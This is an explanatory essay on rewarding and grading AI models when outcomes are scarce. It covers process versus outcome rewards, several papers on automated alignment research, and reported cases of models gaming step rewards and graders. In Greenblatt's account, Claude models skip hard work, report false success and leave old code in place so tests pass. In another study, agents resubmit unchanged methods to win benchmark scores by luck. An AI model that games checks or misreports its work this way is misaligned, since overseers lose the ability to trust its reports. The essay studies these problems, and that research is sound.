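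Missing null results can make the starting probability for the next hypothesis too high. Suppose 20 of every 100 drug targets work, but journals publish 18 of those successes and only 24 of the 80 failures. A system that relies on published papers will estimate that 43% of targets work (18 of 42). With the same two findings as before, it would give the new target a 79% chance of working instead of 56%, even if it counted the shared dataset correctly.

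## Grading and training when outcomes are scarce

Developers also use grades to train models. Training makes a model produce more of whatever scored well, so a grading mistake does harm beyond the one misjudged answer.

### One batch of four answers

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, a grader gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, use a standard formula for the strength of this push:

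*push = (reward − average reward in the batch) / standard deviation of rewards in the batch*

A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Suppose a model answers the diabetes question four times, and the developer treats any probability above 50% as a prediction that the drug works:

| Answer | Push if the drug fails | Push if it works | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73%, from a correct reading of the pilot trial | −0.58 | +0.58 | +0.26 |
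| 73%, from the same reasoning in other words | −0.58 | +0.58 | +0.26 |
| 96%, after counting the press release as a second trial | −0.58 | +0.58 | +0.26 |
| 7%, after swapping the columns | +1.73 | −1.73 | −0.79 |

If the drug fails, training reinforces only the column swap. It also discourages the two well-reasoned errors exactly as much as the double-counting.

The last column assumes that drugs with this evidence work 73% of the time. Over many such questions, the pushes favour reading the table correctly, so outcome rewards can teach sound reasoning if the developer has enough known outcomes. But these rewards would never correct the double-counting, because answers of 96% and 73% both predict that the drug works. A reward based on the Brier score would correct it, since an answer of 73% has a better expected score (0.20) than one of 96% (0.25).

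Ding and colleagues used an AI judge to look for flawed reasoning in right answers to mathematics problems. The judge found it in 20% to 40% of them, depending on the model. When they trained a small model on final answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers still had flawed reasoning. Treating those answers as wrong slowed early progress but led to better results later. They conclude that right answers reached through flawed reasoning help a model that can't yet solve the problems properly, but hold it back once it can.

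The method therefore cuts the reward for a flawed right answer from 1 to 0. In a batch with two sound right answers, one flawed right answer and one wrong answer, this changes the push on the flawed answer from +0.58 to −0.30. In the diabetes batch, the column swap still gets +1.73, because the other three answers are wrong and the formula compares the answers only with one another.

A model trained with a faulty reward does not always learn to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming tasks in which programs earn a reward by passing tests. Of the rewarded programs, 8.8% failed a stricter set of tests, and about half of those were definitely wrong. The paper attributes this to selection rather than learning, meaning that training rewarded wrong programs without teaching the model to exploit the tests.

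*Right Answer, Wrong Method* suggests that answer-only rewards also explain why models guess and then check on hard science questions, since a guess sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. Nobody has yet tested this by training models with and without such rewards.

### Early comparisons of answer and step rewards

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school mathematics problems. They trained one version of a language model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another on step-by-step solutions written by people. The two versions got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively.

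The models differed more in their reasoning. Human raters found a false step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's right answers and 11.4% of the other model's. In one case, the model reached the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The rates are imprecise because raters often disagreed. Counting only errors that both raters saw gives 7.9% and 4.8%, and counting errors that either saw gives 31.7% and 18.0%.

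Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which learn to predict grades. One was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with human labels for individual steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a false step usually makes the final answer wrong.

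About six months later, OpenAI researchers released 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used these labels to train a process reward model, which then selected one solution from many for each test problem. The selected solutions were correct for 78.2% of the problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, 72.9% of its selections were correct, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

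Step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained the reward models on identical solutions. But in all these tests the reward models only chose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether it would learn to write solutions that score well without being correct.

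### How models game step rewards

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition problems using only a process reward model's scores. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while the model solved fewer than 4% of the problems, and changes in style accounted for 43% of the increase in scores. This may be close to a worst case, because a model that can solve so few problems has little to gain from trying to solve them.

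Other papers describe particular tricks, including *ScalePRM* (2025), which is about training process reward models:

| What the developer rewarded | What the model learned to do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The share of steps that are correct | Split simple operations into many trivial steps | *ScalePRM* |
| The quality of the whole response | Fail the problem, then add one that was already solved | *ScalePRM* |
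| The share of steps before the first error | Skip any step it was unsure about | Ding and colleagues |
| The share of human criticisms that an AI judge also makes | List far too many criticisms | *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* |
| The same, with a penalty for unmatched criticisms | Repeat one criticism many times | *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* |

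A model could game the reasoning criteria that predicted accuracy in the forecasting tournament in the same way. The forecasters were not writing to get high scores from GPT-4o, but a model trained on those scores would learn to do so.

Step rewards work better when the grader knows what a particular problem requires. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gave the grader a separate checklist for each problem, which reduced miracle steps by 71% compared with answer-only training. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from one competition, the model solved 62.6% of the problems with valid reasoning at least once, up from 26.7%.

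A developer could avoid penalizing well-reasoned errors by rewarding good reasoning even when the answer is wrong. *LongTraceRL* (2026) tried this on questions about long documents, and the average score on its benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 57.1. Wrong answers earned so much partial credit that the total reward rose even as the model's answers and reasoning got worse. The model increasingly listed names from the documents that might earn credit.

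The documents contain what the model needs to answer these questions, so a wrong answer usually means that the model made a mistake, and withholding the credit makes sense. But a forecast about the diabetes drug has a 27% chance of being wrong even when the reasoning is careful.

### Rewarding a judge's reasons

AI judges can also learn to reach the right verdict for poor reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this using pairs of responses that human experts had compared. They split each expert's explanation into separate reasons and asked AI judges for a verdict and a list of reasons. Another model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gives.

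In one case, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called *Tips*. The experts preferred Response B for four reasons, including that Response A left out the game's name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons were the emoji and the layout, which matched none of the experts' four. The larger o3 matched three. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested, most of them from 2025, scored only about 40%.

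Wang and colleagues then trained judges with two alternative rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict's score (1 or 0) by a score for the reasons, so a judge had to get both right. The score for reasons is higher when those that match an expert's come early in the judge's list. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches are the judge's fourth and fifth reasons instead, the score is 0.16.

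| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched, general comparisons | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human reasons matched, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing the two | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

During training, both kinds of judge earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the decline. Wang and colleagues explain that careful checking takes effort and adds little reward when only the answer is graded, so the judge falls back on clues that are easier to use.

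The rise from 25% to 37% is partly expected, because the training rewarded almost the same thing the test measured. On creative writing, where the annotators were different, the gain was only about one percentage point. Two benchmarks that score only verdicts provide better evidence. Training on both verdicts and reasoning raised the larger judge's accuracy from 75.7% to 82.0% on one and from 84.9% to 87.1% on the other. Wang and colleagues also used the judges to train a writing model, and the judge trained on both produced the better writer.

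Rationale consistency measures how well a judge's reasons match those of human experts, so a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the experts missed. Rewarding reasons alone also failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. The combined reward avoids this, but it requires a known verdict for every case and is zero when the judge reasons well but reaches the wrong verdict.

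### When no outcome arrives in time

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome rewards when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process rewards otherwise. For some tasks, no such measure exists and graders can't reliably judge the steps either. In May 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argued that research on the safety of future AI systems includes many such tasks.

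In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

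Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about behaviour after release. They also have to combine many results that may share a mistake.

Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a system is safe. If the papers are independent and the odds start even, the final odds are 1,024 to 1, or a risk of about 0.1% that the system is unsafe. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The risk is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even though no paper contains an error beyond the shared assumption.

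In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like this, but here developers might release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same problem, but give four main reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch.

**Training favours errors that reviewers miss.** The experiments on step rewards support this reason best, but more errors won't necessarily get through. Suppose an agent's papers contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They miss 24 in total. If training removes every error they caught, the next papers contain 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch only 43% of the errors, but they miss about 14 instead of 24. They would miss more than before only if training also created new errors that are hard to see. The judges trained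 on verdicts show that this can happen, although another AI model could identify their one-sided praise.

**AI mistakes may not resemble human ones.** Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. But unfamiliar mistakes are not always hard to find, and reviewers can check for them once they know about them. There is less evidence for this reason than for the first.

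**People may be unable to follow the arguments of systems far more capable than they are.** A computer can check a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read, but a safety assessment also depends on judgements that nobody knows how to formalise. This reason is strong for the stage of the plan that involves such systems, and much weaker for the earlier stages, when agents work at the level of human experts.

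**AI agents may make the same errors.** Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. Human researchers also share assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through the aether, an invisible medium that does not exist. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether AI agents are more alike than people are.

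They also mention the volume of AI research, which could force reviewers to hurry and make shared errors harder to trace.

### Work that looks better than it is

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes problems of this kind in everyday use, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. On large tasks that were hard to check, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the difficult parts, reported success and played down what was missing.

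In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still ran the old code and passed. The model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

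Adding an AI reviewer helped, but the reviewer often accepted the first agent's description of its work, sometimes even when instructed to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Agents that cheated could get better reviews despite achieving less. In controlled experiments, AI judges were similarly lenient towards bad reasoning that led to a correct answer.

Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work for looking successful. He says that he uses AI for unusually difficult and long projects, where such problems are more common. He thought there was about a 70% chance that these problems would become much less common on similar tasks within a year, but that they would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree.

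The account suggests some easy precautions. A reviewer should inspect the files and logs before reading the agent's summary, and the instructions should name the kinds of cheating to look for. Asking the agent directly what it left undone also helps. In another of Greenblatt's examples, an agent showed him a sample from a faulty dataset without comment, then identified the fault as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

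### Judging the research or the system that produced it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more optimistic view in an essay from April 2025. He distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, by which he means the AI system and how its developers made it, not the steps of an argument. A reader who cannot check a physics textbook, for example, can still ask who wrote it and how reliable they are.

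An evaluator can decide how far to trust an AI system on other tasks by measuring how it behaves on tasks with known answers or by studying its internal workings. Both methods resemble the reliabilist's test. People judge colleagues in both ways too, but Carlsmith notes that evidence about motives may be harder to get for an AI system.

The weak point is generalising from tasks that people can check to tasks they can't. Greenblatt saw the worst behaviour on the hardest-to-check tasks, so a good record on easy-to-check tasks may make an AI look better than it is. Carlsmith accepts that this generalisation needs evidence, and wants experiments on how behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another.

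He is optimistic mainly about empirical research, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest. He compares it to biology and physics, where people have a good record of judging one another's work because experiments can contradict a bad idea. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other sciences. At first, the research only has to be as good as that of top human experts, which makes it easier to check than the work of a far more capable system.

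Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, such as developing overall safety strategies, where people can only think and argue. He hopes AI agents could first do a lot of empirical work on methods of evaluation, then use those methods to help judge conceptual research.

Bowkis and colleagues would still object that someone has to decide what the experiments imply about a future system. Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual. They disagree mainly about how much difficult conceptual work is needed before AI agents can do expert-level safety research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of that work themselves, but neither side has direct evidence.

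### Choosing problems with a measurable result

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers instead chose safety problems that already had benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as one reason for this choice. The ten problems included deception, flattery and making up facts.

For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model, with about 30 minutes of computing time per attempt. Three to five benchmarks measured the problem. Each method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each benchmark, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero. The agents had to describe each method before they saw its result, much as in a registered report. A separate benchmark, which the agents never saw,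 tested whether the improvement carried over.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' methods beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers addressed, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is luck.

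The agents also tried to exploit luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of the 39 the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor was also an AI model, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The experiment provides some evidence that agents produce similar work. The same basic technique was used in 98% of the methods proposed for flattery and 95% of those for power-seeking. The agents had read the same survey of earlier research and could see one another's results, so a human team might also have converged. The similarity matters more when someone counts ten similar papers as ten independent pieces of evidence than when a benchmark scores each method.

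These results support Carlsmith's optimism about empirical work, but they do not answer Bowkis and colleagues' objection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks only approximate behaviour after release, and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. Someone still has to decide whether a better score on a deception benchmark means a model will be honest when people use it.

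For research without a benchmark, Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on problems with known answers. Agents could work on projects that people finished too recently to appear in the agents' training data. In another exercise, one team would tell an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help. The share of errors the second team found would measure how well the review works before real outcomes are known. That share might overstate how well reviewers would do in practice, because errors an agent plants on request may be easier to find than those training produces.
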